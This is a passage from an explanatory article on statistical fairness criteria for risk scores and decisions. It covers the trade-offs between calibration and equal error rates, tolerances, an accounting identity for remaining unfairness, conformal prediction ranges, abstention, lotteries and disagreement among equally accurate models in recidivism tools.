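| Score of flagged people | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Score of unflagged people | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| False positive rate | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| False negative rate | 46% | 46% |
| Brier score (originally 0.16) | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The condition is easy to meet when the threshold is above both base rates or below both, since the office can then flag nobody or everybody, but such flags are useless. Meeting it with a threshold between the base rates requires real predictive power in both groups. Suppose t is 0.4 and the office has no useful records on B. Its flags in B are then unrelated to the outcome, and equal error rates would make them unrelated in A too. Half of A's unflagged members would have the outcome, which is too many for a threshold of 0.4, and only 32 per cent of B's flagged members would, which is too few. Better records widen the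 range of possible solutions.

The new scores carry less information, because in A the 16 high scorers whom the office leaves unflagged now share a score with the low-risk members. Reich and Vijaykumar reduce this loss with a second calculation that finds the most accurate calibrated score for the chosen error rates. In A it would mix those 16 with slightly more than 16 low scorers, give them all a score just under 0.5, and leave the other low scorers at 0.2. The Brier scores would then be about 0.19 and 0.17. Every new score is an average of old ones, so the scores move closer together while each group's average stays the same. A lender with access to the original scores would have good reason to use them instead.

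Reich and Vijaykumar applied the method to the Broward County scores, with a threshold of 0.54, and removed the gap in error rates between Black and white defendants while keeping the scores calibrated. They also used a national survey of American households to simulate a lender. The outcome was whether people paid their rent, mortgage and utility bills throughout 2016, and the groups were people with and without education beyond secondary school. In this simulation, they equalized only the approval rate among people who paid.

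| Score | Lender's loss | Payers approved, more educated | Payers approved, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate, all data | 0.517 | 79.5% | 66.1% |
| Calibrated, with equal approval of payers | 0.532 | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Most accurate, without sensitive data | 0.591 | 60.3% | 51.8% |

Equal approval increased the lender's loss, but keeping the score calibrated as well did not increase it further. The adjusted score was also better for the lender, and for payers in both groups, than the common practice of leaving out sensitive data. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the version without sensitive data used only about 800 hand-picked variables out of more than 2,000, and so left out much more than race and sex. Another drawback of equal approval was that the share approved rose from 26 to 34 per cent among less educated people who went on to miss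 a payment.

Separating the score from the decision also helps with predictive parity, which Benger and Ligett derive from calibrated scores. If calibration is imperfect but no score is off by more than 2 percentage points in any group, their method keeps the groups' positive predictive values within 4 points of each other.

### What small tolerances allow

Few offices need error rates to match exactly. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) suggest in *The Possibility of Fairness* that a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points may be acceptable, depending on the use. They conclude that models meeting three conditions at once are "abundant, rather than rare" when small differences are allowed.

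Their one exact formula concerns the false positive rate, the false negative rate and overall accuracy. Let d be the difference in base rates and γ the tolerance on each measure. Of all possible pairs of error rates for the first group, the share compatible with the tolerances is

4γ/d − 4γ²/d²

For A and B, d is 0.18. A tolerance of 5 points allows 80 per cent of the pairs, and a tolerance of 2 points allows 40 per cent. These figures are less encouraging than they look, because half of the pairs describe rules worse than chance and the formula does not account for whether any records could produce the rest. Equal accuracy also conflicts with equal error rates much less than predictive parity does. If both error rates are 20 per cent in both groups, accuracy is 80 per cent in both, whatever the base rates.

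Bell and colleagues used a computer to count solutions for the harder combination, which replaces accuracy with positive predictive value, on a grid of whole percentages. They found 3,640 solutions with no tolerance and 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. With a tolerance of 5 points, there were many solutions as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points.

Groups A and B confirm that this can work with real constraints on what the records reveal. The office leaves 17 or 18 of A's high scorers unflagged by lot, and in B flags all the high scorers and about two low scorers:

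| | Group A | Group B | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 13.0% | 8.0% | 5.0 |
| False negative rate | 48.0% | 48.9% | 0.9 |
| Positive predictive value | 80.0% | 75.0% | 5.0 |
| Wrong decisions per 100 people | 30.5 | 21.1 | |

All three measures are within 5 points, but about 26 per cent of decisions are wrong, up from 20. Among people without the outcome, members of A are still 1.6 times as likely to be flagged as members of B. A tolerance in percentage points is lax when rates are low. Bell and colleagues give the example of false positive rates of 0.2 and 4 per cent, which pass a 5-point test although one is twenty times the other.

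In their tests on data they therefore required each measure in one group to be between 0.8 and 1.2 times its value in the reference group. They took 16 outcomes from five sources (Ukrainian school-leaving exams, Portuguese school results, Taiwanese loans, a Bangladeshi diabetes study and the American Community Survey) and split people by sex, race, education or place of residence, which made 32 cases. In each case they looked for a selection of people that met all the conditions and in which 70 per cent had the outcome. They found one for every selection size in 15 cases, for only some sizes in 14, and for no size in 3.

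| Outcome and groups | Base rates | Share of people the office could select |
|---|---|---|
| High income, men and women | 47% and 36% | Any |
| Travel time to work, four racial groups | 49% to 69% | 5% to 55% |
| Diabetes, women and men | 90% and 45% | 5% to 10% |
| German exam, rural and urban pupils | 27% and 9% | None |
| Ukrainian exam, boys and girls | 11% and 4% | None |

The result depends on the cases. In 24 of the 32, the base rates differed by less than 10 points, a smaller gap than in Broward County. Bell and colleagues also argue that selecting fewer people makes fairness easier to achieve, since the selected people are then the surest cases. Part of this effect is an artefact of the test. Selecting 5 per cent of people when 62 per cent have diabetes misses more than 90 per cent of the patients, so the two groups' false negative rates are bound to be similar. Rates of 98 and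 88 per cent pass the test, although patients in the second group are six times as likely to be selected.

A more serious limitation is that the program that searched for these selections used everyone's actual outcome. The search proved that a fair selection is mathematically possible, but not that a model working from records could find one. Bell and colleagues leave open how to find such a model.

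Dividing people into finer groups makes the task harder, because base rates differ at least as much between subgroups as between the groups that contain them. In the income data, the largest difference was 11 points by sex, 20 by race, and 30 by race and sex together. Small groups also produce large gaps by chance. Narla measured the largest difference in error rates between any two groups in the COMPAS data and found a gap of 100 percentage points for one model. Leaving out groups with fewer than 30 test records, which together held 8 of the 1,235 people, reduced that gap to 30 points. An office that sets a tolerance for such gaps therefore also has to set a minimum group size.

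### An equation for the unfairness that remains

Elzayn and Goldin ask how much unfairness is unavoidable in a score. They assume that the score is globally calibrated, meaning calibrated for the whole population but not necessarily within each group.

Imbalance is the gap between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. Elzayn and Goldin weight the gap for each outcome by

P(Y = y) × P(A | Y = y) × P(B | Y = y)

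so a gap counts most where there are many people and both groups are well represented. Miscalibration is the gap between the groups' outcome rates among people with the same score, and its weights have the same form, with the score in place of the outcome. Write I for total weighted imbalance and M for total weighted miscalibration. The accounting identity is

I + M = Brier score × [P(A | Y = 1) − P(A | Y = 0)]

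The proof uses covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. If one cuts a population into slices, the covariance in the whole is the average covariance inside the slices plus the covariance between the slices' averages. Let G be 1 for members of A and 0 for members of B. Slicing by score, and then by outcome, gives

Cov(Y, G) = M + Cov(S, G)

Cov(S, G) = I + Cov(E[S | Y], E[G | Y])

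The first line relies on global calibration, which makes the average outcome at each score equal to the score. Now let p be the base rate of the whole population, u and v the average scores of people with and without the outcome, and D the difference in square brackets above. With a yes-or-no outcome, Cov(Y, G) is p(1 − p)D, and the last term is p(1 − p)(u − v)D. Combining the lines gives

I + M = p(1 − p)(1 − u + v)D

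For a calibrated score with Brier score L, 1 − u = L/p and v = L/(1 − p), as in the proof for a single group. Substituting these reduces the right side to L × D.

In the example, group A contains 50 of the 82 people with the outcome and 50 of the 118 people without it. D is therefore 0.610 − 0.424 = 0.186, and the total is 0.16 × 0.186 = 0.030. The scores are calibrated in both groups, so the whole total comes from imbalance. The gap of 0.18 among people with the outcome has a weight of 0.098 and contributes 0.018. The gap of 0.085 among people without it has a weight of 0.144 and contributes 0.012. The weights add up to 0.24, so the total corresponds to a weighted average gap of about 12 percentage points.

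The same sum can be done for two adjustments that the office might make:

| | Original scores | Everyone in A scores 0.5 | Equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Imbalance, people with the outcome | 0.018 | 0 | 0 |
| Imbalance, people without the outcome | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0 |
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0 | 0.037 |
| Total | 0.030 | 0.038 | 0.037 |

Setting all of A's scores to 0.5 removes the imbalance among people with the outcome but triples it among people without it. The last column treats the randomized rule as a score with two values, the outcome rates among all flagged and all unflagged people. The rule removes all of the imbalance but introduces a larger amount of miscalibration. An adjustment that keeps the Brier score the same can only exchange one form of unfairness for another, and an adjustment that raises the Brier score increases the total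 unfairness.

The Brier score cannot fall below the irreducible loss, and D depends only on the population, so the total cannot fall below the irreducible loss times D. For A and B this lower bound is 0.030, which the original scores already reach. New information that halved the irreducible loss would also halve the bound.

### Terms that cancel

The total is a net figure, and Elzayn and Goldin point out that unfairness against one group can offset unfairness against the other. Suppose the office learns to predict every outcome in A perfectly but loses its records on B, so everyone in B now scores 0.32. People with the outcome score 1 in A and 0.32 in B, while people without it score 0 in A and 0.32 in B. Both gaps are almost four times as wide as before, yet the total falls from 0.030 to 0.020, because A's members are overrated relative to B's among people with the outcome and underrated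 among people without it.

Elzayn and Goldin describe accuracy and fairness as complements, because a lower Brier score always means a lower total. This example shows that a lower total may mean little to the people in B. A very small group also has little weight, so it can suffer severe errors without much effect on the total. Elzayn and Goldin suggest that a regulator who cares about the largest gap, or about gaps regardless of direction, could minimize that instead of the total and use the identity as a constraint.

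Smola and Smola prove a bound in which opposing gaps can't cancel. In either group, the average absolute error, |S − Y|, multiplied by the difference in base rates is at most the sum of three gaps, all counted as positive. The first is the difference between the groups in how far average scores depart from base rates. The other two are the imbalances, each weighted by how common its outcome is in the other group. For group B's original scores, the product is 0.058 and the sum is 0.13. After the office loses B's records, the sum is 0.50, which reflects the harm that cancels out in the net figure. The average absolute error is never less than the Brier score, so irreducible uncertainty sets a minimum for this measure too.

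On the COMPAS data, Elzayn and Goldin trained four types of model to predict new arrests, without race as an input, and gave them more and more of the recorded features. They recalibrated every model for the whole population. The total fell with the Brier score, closely matching the identity. Because the identity is true by algebra, this match mainly confirms that their estimates were sound. The division of the total between miscalibration and imbalance is more informative. It shifted as they added features, and some terms changed sign.

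They then tried standard fairness methods from two widely used software packages. Methods that reduced imbalance tended to increase miscalibration, and vice versa. Most also lost accuracy, which raised the total. In another test, they penalized a model for imbalance among people who were arrested again. On COMPAS, this reversed the direction of the imbalance among people who were not arrested again. On three other datasets, covering incomes, credit and bank marketing, penalizing imbalance among people with the outcome sometimes also reduced it among people without the outcome.

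The version of the identity for decisions uses gaps in error rates and gaps in outcome rates among flagged and unflagged people. With Barenstein's corrected counts for Broward County and ProPublica's threshold, the total is about 0.028, and unequal error rates account for about half of it. The rest arises because Black defendants were arrested again more often than white defendants, among both the flagged and the unflagged. Some of that difference comes from grouping the ten scores into two categories.

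### Outcomes that are not yes or no

Many outcomes vary in degree, such as the cost of a patient's care or the share of a loan that a borrower repays. Elzayn and Goldin show that calibration and balance can both hold exactly for such outcomes, even when predictions are imperfect and groups differ on average.

Their counterexample can be put in terms of loans. The share of a loan that is repaid is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across borrowers. A lender can tell from the records only whether a borrower will repay more than half, so the best prediction is 0.75 for those who will and 0.25 for those who won't. Group E makes up 90 per cent of the borrowers with a prediction of 0.75 and 10 per cent of those with a prediction of 0.25, and group F makes up the rest. Among borrowers with the same prediction, group is unrelated to the share repaid.

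Members of E repay 70 per cent on average and members of F repay 30 per cent. Borrowers who score 0.75 repay an average of 75 per cent in both groups, so the score is calibrated. The share a borrower repays determines which half they are in, so two borrowers who repay the same share always have the same score. The score is therefore balanced as well as calibrated, even though no individual prediction is exact.

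The example works because the lender's records are perfect in the one respect in which the groups differ. Everything the lender cannot predict, such as whether a borrower repays 60 or 90 per cent, is unrelated to group. Elzayn and Goldin's general conditions also imply that a person's record must determine exactly how common each group is among people with that person's outcome. A lender whose records sometimes put a borrower in the wrong half would not meet these conditions. The exception is therefore narrow, and it is unlikely to help an office that is uncertain about the very thing that separates the groups.

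Elzayn and Goldin also prove that the impossibility holds again under two further assumptions. The first is that a group's share of the population rises or falls steadily as the outcome increases. The second is that the average prediction never changes by more than the outcome does. The loan example breaks the second assumption, because a borrower who repays 51 per cent scores 0.75 and one who repays 49 per cent scores 0.25. Such jumps are unlikely because predictions from noisy records usually vary less than outcomes, though Elzayn and Goldin note that this depends on how the model is built.

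With graded outcomes, the total is also no longer simply related to accuracy. It depends on whether the errors are concentrated at outcomes where one group is more common, so a more accurate model can have a larger total than a less accurate one.

### People who respond to the rule

The total in the accounting identity can also fall because D falls, which happens when base rates move closer together. In April 2026, in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Elizabeth Maggie Penn and John Patty proposed using the consequences of a decision to bring base rates closer. Their model suits cases such as tax compliance, where people choose the outcome and know how they will be judged.

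In the model, the outcome is compliance and the flag is a favourable decision, such as being spared an audit. Complying costs a person c, and the favourable decision is worth r, which Penn and Patty call the stakes. If compliers receive the decision with probability a and other people with probability b, a person complies when

r × (a − b) ≥ c

An office first equalizes a and b across groups by making some decisions at random. It then sets the stakes for each group so that the same share of each group complies. Predictive parity follows because the error rates and base rates are now equal across groups. Penn and Patty prove that such stakes always exist in their model, and that they can be set without rewarding anyone for breaking the rules.

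The stakes must often differ between groups. Suppose the costs of complying follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in one group and on 1 in the other. People whose cost is below 0 comply without any incentive, which is 50 per cent of the first group and 16 per cent of the second. If a − b is 0.5, the office can raise the second group's rate to 50 per cent by making a favourable decision worth 2 to its members and nothing to members of the first group. Both statistical conditions then hold, but the same decision has different consequences for the two groups.

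The same stakes can work for both groups if the cost distributions cross at a positive cost. Suppose the first group's costs are still centred on 0 but have a standard deviation of 2. Then 84 per cent of each group has costs below 2, and stakes of 4 for everyone lead that share to comply. If the distributions cross at a negative cost, equal stakes require the office to reward people for not complying. In Penn and Patty's example, this lowers compliance from 50 per cent in one group and 84 per cent in the other to 16 per cent in both, which no tax authority would want.

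Penn and Patty present the scheme as a proof that a solution exists, not as a policy. To set the stakes, an office would need to know how the burden of complying varies among people in each group, and people would have to understand the rule well enough to respond to it. The scheme also requires larger stakes when prediction is less accurate. In the first example, if noisier records reduced a − b from 0.5 to 0.1, the stakes needed for the second group would rise from 2 to 10.

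## Ranges, abstention and lotteries for cases a score cannot settle

The methods described so far produce a decision about everyone, even in doubtful cases. An office can also report a range of likely outcomes, pass doubtful cases to a person, decide by lottery, or give people the benefit of the doubt when equally accurate models disagree about them.

### Ranges with equal coverage

A hospital that predicts how often patients will see a doctor could report a range, such as four to nine visits, instead of a single number. The range covers a patient if the true number falls inside it. Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *With Malice Towards None*, proposed equalized coverage, which requires the ranges to cover a chosen share of people, such as 90 per cent, in every group. They achieve this with conformal prediction, which works with any model. In its simplest form, the method has five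 steps:

1. Split the past cases at random into a training half and a calibration half.
2. Train the model on the training half.
3. For each member of one group in the calibration half, measure the distance between the prediction and the true outcome.
4. Sort these errors from smallest to largest. If there are 99 of them and the target is 90 per cent, pick the 90th.
5. For a new member of that group, report the prediction plus or minus this error. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for the other groups.

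If the new person comes from the same population as the 99, their error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a joint ranking. It is therefore among the 90 smallest with probability 0.9. For a group with m calibration cases and a permitted miss rate of α, and provided no two errors are equal,

1 − α ≤ P(outcome in range | G = g) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(m + 1)

The guarantee holds even for a bad model, because larger errors lead to wider ranges. But it applies on average over the whole group, so the ranges may cover some types of people less often. It can also fail if the population changes after the office collects its data.

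Romano and colleagues tested the method by predicting how much 15,656 Americans used medical services. They also tried a version in which the width of the range varies from person to person. This version starts from estimates of each person's 5th and 95th percentiles, then widens or narrows the range by an amount calculated from the calibration cases.

| Method | Coverage, non-white | Coverage, white | Average width, non-white | Average width, white |
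|---|---|---|---|---|
| One margin for everyone | 92.0% | 87.1% | 2.91 | 2.91 |
| One margin for each group | 90.4% | 90.2% | 2.74 | 3.15 |
| Widths that vary by person, adjusted for each group | 90.2% | 90.1% | 2.53 | 3.10 |

The widths are on a logarithmic scale. Equal coverage made the ranges wider for white people than for non-white people, which could itself be called unfair. Romano and colleagues reply that the difference shows how much less predictable the outcomes of one group are to the model, and that hiding it would remove a reason to collect more data or measure better features.

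For a yes-or-no outcome, the range becomes a set that contains "yes", "no" or both. In groups A and B, where every true risk is 0.8 or 0.2, naming the likelier outcome is right 80 per cent of the time. To reach 90 per cent coverage, the office has to give half of each group the set "yes or no", which is always correct but uninformative. If it chooses those people by lot, coverage and set size are the same in both groups. But among people who have the outcome, the sets cover 90 per cent in A and only 75 per cent in B, because half of such people in B have a score of 0.2.

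The two readings of equal treatment also conflict for ranges. *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) proposes equal coverage across groups among people with the same outcome as an alternative to equalized coverage, and concludes that the two are generally incompatible.

### What happens when people use the sets

When a prediction set contains several possible answers, someone still has to choose one. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested how much such sets help people choose. They recruited 600 people for three tasks: naming the occupation of someone in a photograph shown for one second, naming the occupation described in a short biography, and identifying the emotion in a voice recording. Each participant answered 50 questions, either without help or with one of three kinds of prediction set.

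For each group of people in the photographs, biographies or recordings, the researchers estimated how much the sets multiplied the odds of a correct answer. The ratio of the largest factor to the smallest is 1 if the sets help equally with every group.

| Task and groups | Gap in average set size, ordinary sets | Gap in average set size, equal coverage | Ratio of benefits, ordinary sets | Ratio of benefits, equal coverage |
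|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, by age | 0.75 | 3.16 | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Biographies, by gender | 0.03 | 0.43 | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Recordings, by gender | 0.07 | 0.71 | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Equal coverage widened the disparity in all three tasks. With ordinary sets, participants improved about equally on women's and men's voices. With equal coverage, their odds of a correct answer rose by 43 per cent for women's voices and 12 per cent for men's. Many of the estimates for single groups were not statistically significant, so the evidence is mainly that the three tasks agree.

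Cresswell and colleagues attribute the result to set size. To cover a harder group as often as an easier one, the method has to add more answers to the harder group's sets, and people benefit less from larger sets. Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalizing set sizes instead of coverage, and *Beyond Procedure* (2026) develops that approach.

Their own data suggest that equal set sizes are not enough. For the biographies, one method produced sets whose average size differed by only 0.01 between women and men, but they raised the odds of a correct answer by 91 per cent for women's biographies and by 42 per cent for men's, a disparity as large as the one under equal coverage.

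If one group is harder to predict, making its sets as small as the other group's also makes them miss the right answer more often. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) treats set size as a measure of ambiguity and uses results from information theory to explain when large sets may be unavoidable. An office that shortens such sets makes them easier to use but overstates how much it can predict.

### Passing doubtful cases to a person

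In selective prediction, also called selective classification, the model decides only when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise abstains, leaving the decision to someone such as a doctor or case worker. Abstaining usually makes the remaining decisions more accurate on average, but Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that it can widen accuracy gaps between groups.

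One of their examples concerns chest X-rays. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then makes confident mistakes about patients who have fluid but no tube, and these are the patients whom doctors may not have diagnosed yet. The following invented numbers show how abstention can make this worse:

| | 100 other patients | 100 patients with fluid but no tube |
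|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 60 | 20 |
| Unsure and right | 20 | 25 |
| Unsure and wrong | 15 | 25 |
| Confident and wrong | 5 | 30 |
| Accuracy without abstention | 80% | 45% |
| Accuracy after abstaining on unsure cases | 92% | 40% |

Abstention removes the unsure cases, both right and wrong. In the second group, most of the confident predictions that remain are wrong, so accuracy falls. Jones and colleagues prove more generally that as a model abstains more, a group's accuracy rises steadily if it starts above 50 per cent and falls steadily if it starts below. Their proof applies when the distribution of confidence is symmetric and meets a condition on its shape, which many common distributions do.

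They tested five datasets in which models tend to rely on misleading clues. In identifying hair colour in photographs, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the model abstained more. In judging how two sentences relate, abstaining on half of the cases raised accuracy from 65 to 75 per cent for the worst-served group, but from 77 to 95 per cent for the next-worst group.

If a score is calibrated within a group, people with a score of 0.9 or 0.1 get the right decision 90 per cent of the time, and people with a score of 0.6 or 0.4 get it 60 per cent of the time. Dropping the least certain cases therefore cannot make decisions about the rest of the group less accurate. If accuracy does fall, that is a sign of a faulty model.

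Abstention can still widen the gap in accuracy between groups. Group D has 40 members with a true risk of 0.9, 20 at 0.5 and 40 at 0.1. If the office abstains on the 20 at 0.5, its accuracy in D rises from 82 to 90 per cent. In group A, everyone is at 0.8 or 0.2, so all the cases are equally uncertain and accuracy stays at 80 per cent. The gap grows from 2 to 10 points even though every score in both groups equals the true risk.

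Jones and colleagues' remedy is to train the model to minimize error for whichever group currently has the highest error, instead of the average error. This made accuracy more similar across groups before any abstention, and abstaining then improved both average accuracy and accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy. The method requires a group label for everyone in the training data. They also cite earlier work that trains the model to abstain on cases that human experts are likely to get right.

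Neither approach helps if the expert has no more information than the model. A case worker who reads the same file about someone with a true risk of 0.5 will also be wrong half the time. The argument for passing on such cases is that a person can do what the model cannot, such as telephone the applicant or order another test. The office must then pay for that work, and people in the group with more doubtful cases wait longer for an answer. Jones and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the model's own decisions and left the cost of abstention and its uneven use across groups to later research.

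### Lotteries and limited places

Suppose an office has ten places on a training programme and twenty applicants, all with a score of 0.8. Nothing in their records gives a reason to prefer one to another. The office can draw lots, which gives each applicant the same chance. A fixed rule such as alphabetical order would have no better basis, and would exclude the same people every time.

The case for a lottery also applies to people whose scores differ slightly. If the office bases each score on 100 similar past cases, a score near 0.5 has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the office cannot reliably distinguish 0.52 from 0.48. Even if the difference is real, filling 100 places only with people at 0.52 would produce 52 successes on average, only two more than drawing lots among equal numbers of people at 0.52 and 0.48. Unlike random changes made only to equalize error rates,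 this lottery does not affect clear cases.

The difficulty is greater when the office has better records on one group. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, simulated a programme with places for 1 per cent of the population. The group whose scores were more spread out received a large majority of the places.

Suppose an office has 20 places and wants to give them to people who will have the outcome. Groups K and L each have 100 members and a base rate of 20 per cent. The office has good records on K, where 20 members score 0.8 and 80 score 0.05. It has poor records on L, where everyone scores 0.2.

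| Rule | Places for K | Places for L | Places that reach people with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| Lottery among all 200 people | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Equal opportunity | 4 | 16 | 6.4 |
| Proportional fairness | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Equal opportunity requires the office to reach the same share of the people with the outcome in each group. The office can find them easily in K but only by luck in L, so it has to give L most of the places. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that this happens for many natural distributions when base rates are equal, and that the resulting loss has no upper limit. Suppose 1 per cent of each group had the outcome, and the office could use its records to identify all of these people in K but none in L. Equal opportunity would then give about 99 per cent of the places to L, and only about 2 per cent of all places would go to people with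 the outcome.

Proportional fairness instead maximizes the product of the numbers reached in the two groups. The product is small whenever either number is small, so maximizing it neither leaves out L nor gives up most of the successes in K. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove a limit on how many successes are lost under this rule. In the extreme case above, about half of the places would reach people with the outcome.

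They also propose a weaker form of equal opportunity, which counts only the people with the outcome whom the office could have reached by giving all the places to their group. With 20 places, it could reach 16 such people in K or 4 in L. Reaching half of each number, 8 in K and 2 in L, again requires ten places for each group.

All of these rules still use lotteries. In the table, proportional fairness gives ten places to K's 20 high scorers and ten to L's 100 members, and the office has to draw lots within each set.

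Singh and Castillo (2026) point out in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* that people often dislike decisions made by lot. One can reply that choosing among people with the same score is arbitrary with or without a lottery. This reply is weaker for L, whose members share a score only because the office knows so little about them. If one more question would separate them, a lottery saves the office the expense of asking it, while the applicants bear the consequences.

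### When equally accurate models disagree

There is seldom one model that fits past cases best. One model may give more weight to age and another to previous convictions, and both may make the same number of mistakes, but about different people. If each is wrong about 20 per cent of people, they could disagree about as many as 40 per cent. An inmate's parole might then depend on which model the prison happened to adopt.

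Decisions can also change with the training sample, because predictions vary from one sample to another. Cooper and colleagues, whose work Singh and Castillo extend, define a person's self-consistency as the probability that two models of the same kind, trained on samples of the same size, make the same decision about that person. If 90 per cent of the models flag someone, self-consistency is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If the models split evenly, it is 0.5, its minimum.

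Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi (2021), in *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination*, treat disagreement among equally accurate models as a sign of reducible uncertainty. They propose equalizing error rates only among the people on whom the models disagree. In an artificial example, two models were each 80 per cent accurate but disagreed on 29 per cent of people. One model's false positive rate was 32 points higher for one group, while the other model's was 25 points higher for the other group. A standard method for equalizing false positive rates reduced accuracy to 68 per cent, partly by changing decisions about people whose cases were clear.

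Ali and colleagues instead pick one of the models at random for each decision. In this example, using the first model 44 per cent of the time would cancel the overall gap on average and keep accuracy at 80 per cent. The random choice would affect only people on whom the models disagree. The approach assumes that the models are flexible enough to capture the real pattern. If they all leave out the same important fact, they can agree on a wrong prediction that a better model would avoid.

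Singh and Castillo looked for a solution without randomness. They studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend. Its ratings contribute to decisions about parole and prison conditions. They turned the legal definition of reoffending into a program and applied it to 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. A person counted as reoffending if they committed a new crime that led to another prison sentence within five years.

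They then searched for simple points-based models with close to the best accuracy and small gaps in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality, and found 78. The models gave very different weights to the same facts, yet two chosen at random made the same decision about 91 per cent of the inmates released in 2019. All 78 agreed about nearly 70 per cent of the inmates. The agreement between pairs is far above the worst case, which Singh and Castillo's formula puts at an average of 54 per cent for 78 models that are each wrong about 35 per cent of people.

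For the remaining inmates, they propose using the lowest score that any of the 78 models gives. The prison then flags someone only if every model does. Castillo (2026) summarized the policy in November as "In case of doubt, prefer the lower risk". For every 1,000 people released in 2019, of whom about 290 went on to reoffend, the reported error rates imply the following:

| | People flagged who did not reoffend | People not flagged who did |
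|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 37 | 244 |
| One new model, before the search for smaller gaps | 305 | 49 |
| Lowest score from 78 models | 197 | 90 |

Under the lowest-score policy, false positive rates also differed between groups by at most 0.5 percentage points, compared with 7.5 under RisCanvi. False negative rates differed by at most 5.9 points, compared with 15.

The policy classified about 71 per cent of inmates correctly, and the single new model about 65 per cent. Much of this gain probably came from flagging fewer people. The single model flagged about 55 per cent of inmates, but only 29 per cent reoffended, so almost any rule that was more lenient in doubtful cases would have been right more often. When accuracy among people who reoffended and accuracy among people who did not are weighted equally, the policy and the model hardly differ, at 70.6 and 70.0 per cent. A higher threshold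 for a single model might have achieved much the same result.

The main objection is public safety, since the policy misses 41 more people per 1,000 than the single model. Singh and Castillo acknowledge this but note that the policy misses far fewer than the tool now in use. They appeal to the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Inmates rarely have the information to challenge a score, so the policy automatically gives them what they would have won by successfully appealing to another equally good model. The argument applies to punishments but not to benefits such as medical treatment, where using the lowest score would deny help to people whose cases are in doubt.

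The policy also becomes more lenient as the number of models grows, because an extra model can lower someone's score but never raise it. A prison would have to decide in advance which models to use, and that choice would affect leniency much as the choice of threshold does.

Disagreement about a decision does not always mean that much of the uncertainty is reducible. Kuzucu, Cheong and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty as a Fairness Measure*, compare groups by both kinds of uncertainty, which can differ even when error rates are equal. For a person to whom M models give scores s₁ to s_M, with an average of s̄, their measures amount to

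reducible uncertainty = average of (sₘ − s̄)²

irreducible uncertainty = average of sₘ(1 − sₘ)

Suppose half of the models give someone a score of 0.1 and the other half 0.9. The reducible part of the uncertainty is 0.16 and the irreducible part 0.09, so more data could remove much of it. If the scores are instead 0.49 and 0.51, the models still split evenly at a threshold of 0.5, but the reducible part is only 0.0001 and the irreducible part is almost 0.25. Singh and Castillo found that disagreement was concentrated among inmates close to the threshold, as in the second case. More data might show which side of the threshold such an inmate belongs on without making it much clearer whether he will reoffend.

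### Paying for better measurement

An office can also pay to learn more about the people it is unsure of. Suppose 100 people have a true risk of 0.5 given their records, and a miss is as bad as a false alarm. Interviewing them would show that half have a risk of 0.8 and half a risk of 0.2.

| Response | Result for the 100 people | Uncertainty it responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction sets | All receive "yes or no", and the decision remains open | Shows both kinds together |
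| Review by someone with the same file | About 50 wrong decisions | Reducible, if the reviewer notices the model's mistakes |
| Lottery | About 50 wrong decisions, with the risk shared equally | Irreducible |
| Lowest score from several models | About 50 misses if at least one model puts each person below the threshold | Reducible, where the models disagree |
| More training data of the same kind | About 50 wrong decisions | Reducible |
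| Interview | About 20 wrong decisions | Irreducible given the old record |

The interviews prevent 30 wrong decisions, so they are worthwhile if each interview costs less than 30 per cent of the harm of a wrong decision. The other responses can make these people's treatment more open or more even, but not more accurate, because the file contains no more useful information. The Dutch births competition also showed the advantage of asking new questions.

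Interviews are less useful for people far from the threshold. Suppose 100 people have a risk of 0.9, and interviews would divide them into people at 0.95 and people at 0.85. If both risks are above the threshold, the office would flag everyone anyway. An office with a limited budget should therefore interview the people on whom it abstains because their scores are near the threshold. It also has to check that the questions separate higher-risk from lower-risk people in every group.

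## Which criterion fairness and the law require

Ranges, lotteries and interviews help an office with doubtful cases, but they do not settle whether it owes people calibrated scores, equal error rates or something else. The impossibility theorems imply a moral dilemma, in which an office wrongs somebody whatever it does, only if fairness requires each of the conflicting criteria. Many scholars see such a dilemma, but some philosophers deny that fairness requires all the criteria.

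### Coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines that each person randomly receives a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The people are then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. A predictor uses the number on each person's label as the score, and predicts that the person will toss heads if the number is above 0.5.

In Room 1, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In Room 2, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the tosses match the labels, the results are:

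| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (people who toss heads) | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Average score of people who toss heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who toss tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share predicted to toss heads | 60% | 50% |
| Wrong predictions | 4 | 8 |

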